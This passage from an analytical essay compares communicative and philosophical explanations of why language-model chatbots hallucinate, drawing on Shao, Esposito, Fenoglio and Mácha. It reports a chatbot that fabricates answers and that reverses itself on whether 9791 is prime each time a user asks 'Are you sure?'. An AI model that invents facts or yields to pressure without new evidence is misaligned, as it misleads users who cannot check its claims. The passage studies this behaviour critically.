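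Conversation can also repair an error if somebody supplies the missing information. After the exchange about the violin, the user tried several corrections. When the user wrote that the bottle had broken, not the violin, the chatbot described the accident correctly. When the user wrote only that "the other thing" had broken, the chatbot wrongly answered that somebody had dropped a bottle. In fact, the violin had landed on the bottle. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot did not grasp the misunderstanding and depended on the words in the correction.

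The chatbot also guessed what the user meant when it could have asked. In another test, the user wrote that Mandy was taller than Bill and Bill was taller than "Chalres", then asked about "Mandi". The chatbot treated Mandi as Mandy. But when the user described Zara and then asked about "Sara", it treated them as two people and replied that it lacked information. Either reading could have been right in both cases, and a person might have checked.

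Feedback that contains no new information can make a chatbot's answers worse. The user asked whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said it was not, because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is not 9791. The user then asked, "Are you sure?", and the chatbot apologised and said 9791 was prime. When the user asked, "Are you now sure?", it went back to its original answer and the same irrelevant multiplication.

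GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models are much better at arithmetic, so these conversations are weak evidence of today's error rates. They do illustrate a limit on repair that doesn't depend on the model. The user knew that the bottle had broken and could tell the model. A user who asks about an obscure conference usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't correct a wrong one. Asking "Are you sure?" may prompt a model to check its work, but it provides no evidence about the conference or about whether the first answer was right.

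The transactional view is most convincing as an explanation of why people believe false answers. If readers assign meaning to text, a fabricated answer can persuade them without any intention behind it. Readers also lack some of the cues they would use with a person. Mr A could notice the doctor's hesitation, but a model may describe an invented judge as fluently as a real one, with nothing in the wording to tell them apart.

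Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, borrows the terms supply and demand to separate how false answers are produced from how people interpret and react to them. The supply-side causes arise before any audience is involved, and include gaps in the data, opaque training and weak checks on output. On the demand side, fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may lead people to trust an answer without examining it. Shao notes that the persuasiveness of hallucinations is still speculative and needs testing.

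People act on false answers. Shao cites a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about bereavement fares, which led to legal proceedings. Some users may not realise that they are dealing with AI. In one survey that Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% recognised that they had. Readers who don't know that a language model wrote a text can't consider that when deciding how far to trust it.

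The supply-and-demand framework fits the evidence better than a purely transactional account because it treats the model's training as a separate factor. It also allows for some overlap, since a vague or contradictory prompt can make a hallucination more likely. Shao describes such cases as co-production by the user and the AI. But the framework classifies causes without measuring them, so it can't predict which of two models will describe the Lindqvist Conference.

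Shao's opening example also differs from a fabrication. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Unlike the invented conference, this claim had a source, which the system failed to identify as a joke. That is arguably a failure to interpret cues, and Barnlund's model fits it quite well.

### Other communicative and philosophical accounts

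Some recent accounts explain hallucination by the role of the chatbot or the reader, without relying on Barnlund. Esposito's theory of artificial communication sets aside the question of whether chatbots are intelligent. It holds that people use a search engine to communicate with the people who wrote the pages it finds, whereas they communicate with a chatbot itself, because it composes its own reply. Esposito argues that hallucinations follow from this role, because the chatbot must respond to every request even when its data or the prompt is inadequate.

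The duty to respond explains why the model doesn't stay silent, but not why it invents a judge, since "I don't know" is also a response. Esposito adds that a model can't recognise its own hallucinations because it doesn't understand the content and has no access to reality outside its data. A model without search indeed can't check whether a conference took place, but it may still have some information about whether it recognises the name. The problem is therefore often that this information doesn't lead it to abstain.

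Esposito's account is more helpful on search. Some chatbots let users choose where to look, such as the medical database PubMed or Reddit. Esposito attributes the lower hallucination rates of such systems to the human judgement that users contribute. A simpler explanation is that the retrieved documents contain facts the model lacked. One could test these explanations by comparing a chatbot's answers when a user chooses a source with its answers when a program chooses the same one. If the answers are equally accurate, the documents matter more than the user's choice.

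Esposito also reports that newer models that reason before answering hallucinate more than their predecessors, and compares them to conversation partners who have become closed to outside contributions. This comparison is hard to test, and the pattern does not hold for all models. In tests by Hu and colleagues, additional reasoning greatly reduced some models' errors.

Fenoglio's account of July 2026 builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication is complete only when a receiver understands an utterance, and on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Because a language model takes on no such commitments, Fenoglio describes hallucination as arising on the receiver's side rather than in the model, when people apply standards of truth to statistically generated text.

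Communication between people and models is asymmetric in three ways on this account:

- Only the human decides whether an output is correct.
- Only humans are accountable for acting on it.
- An output has no standing in a conversation until a human takes it up.

Fenoglio holds that these conditions apply however capable the model becomes.

The transactional account is right that the word "hallucination" depends on what the user wanted: the description of the Norwegian judge is an error only because the user wanted a fact, and would not be one in a novel. The account also gives a clear reason to hold developers and users responsible for what they do with a model's output. But its conditions apply equally to every model, so they can't explain why hallucination rates differ so much between models.

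Fenoglio would probably answer that the theory isn't meant to predict such rates. It concerns a model's standing among people who can hold one another to account, and Fenoglio argues that no evidence about behaviour could settle that. This position is consistent, but it makes the theory more an account of responsibility than of causes. Fenoglio does make a causal claim, that search, outside checks and human oversight reduce hallucinations by changing the context of communication or strengthening verification. But finetuning with "I don't know" labels also reduces hallucinations, without changing the context or the reader.

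One of Fenoglio's examples reverses the third premise of the case against the transactional explanation by keeping the model the same and changing the person. An experienced programmer and a novice each use the model to write software by describing what they want in ordinary language. The experienced programmer gets code that others can maintain, while the novice gets code that looks right but fails under inspection. The experienced programmer may write better prompts, which would reduce hallucination by changing what the model produces. They also catch more of the model's mistakes afterwards, but this doesn't reduce hallucination itself.

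At the other extreme, some philosophers attribute hallucination entirely to the model. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that language models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions, the units that can be true or false. On this view, a model has to represent truth to produce only true claims. Truth belongs to propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, not to single words or tokens. A language model represents tokens and the relations between them, so nothing in it can be marked as true or false.

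Mácha distinguishes this from the problem of unreliable data, because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using statistics, without assuming anything about propositions.

Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts. In one experiment, researchers edited a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it answered "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model stored each fact separately, changing one should not affect the others. The result suggests that facts share parameters, as does the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar names.

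The model may still represent propositions. Information can be spread across many parameters and still be usable, and classifiers can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Mácha more strictly requires a proposition to be a distinct unit that one can find and change independently, and that is linked to some state of affairs. Current models may well fail to meet this requirement, but whether they need to meet it to avoid hallucinating is a separate question. A model can avoid a false claim by abstaining, and finetuning has increased abstention without adding such units.

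A missing representation that all current models share can't explain why some fabricate far more than others, and neither can Fenoglio's asymmetry. Mácha allows that representing propositions would be only one step towards a solution. A model that held every true proposition about conferences separately would find none about the Lindqvist Conference, but it would still need to have learned to respond to that empty result by saying "I don't know" or asking which conference the user meant.
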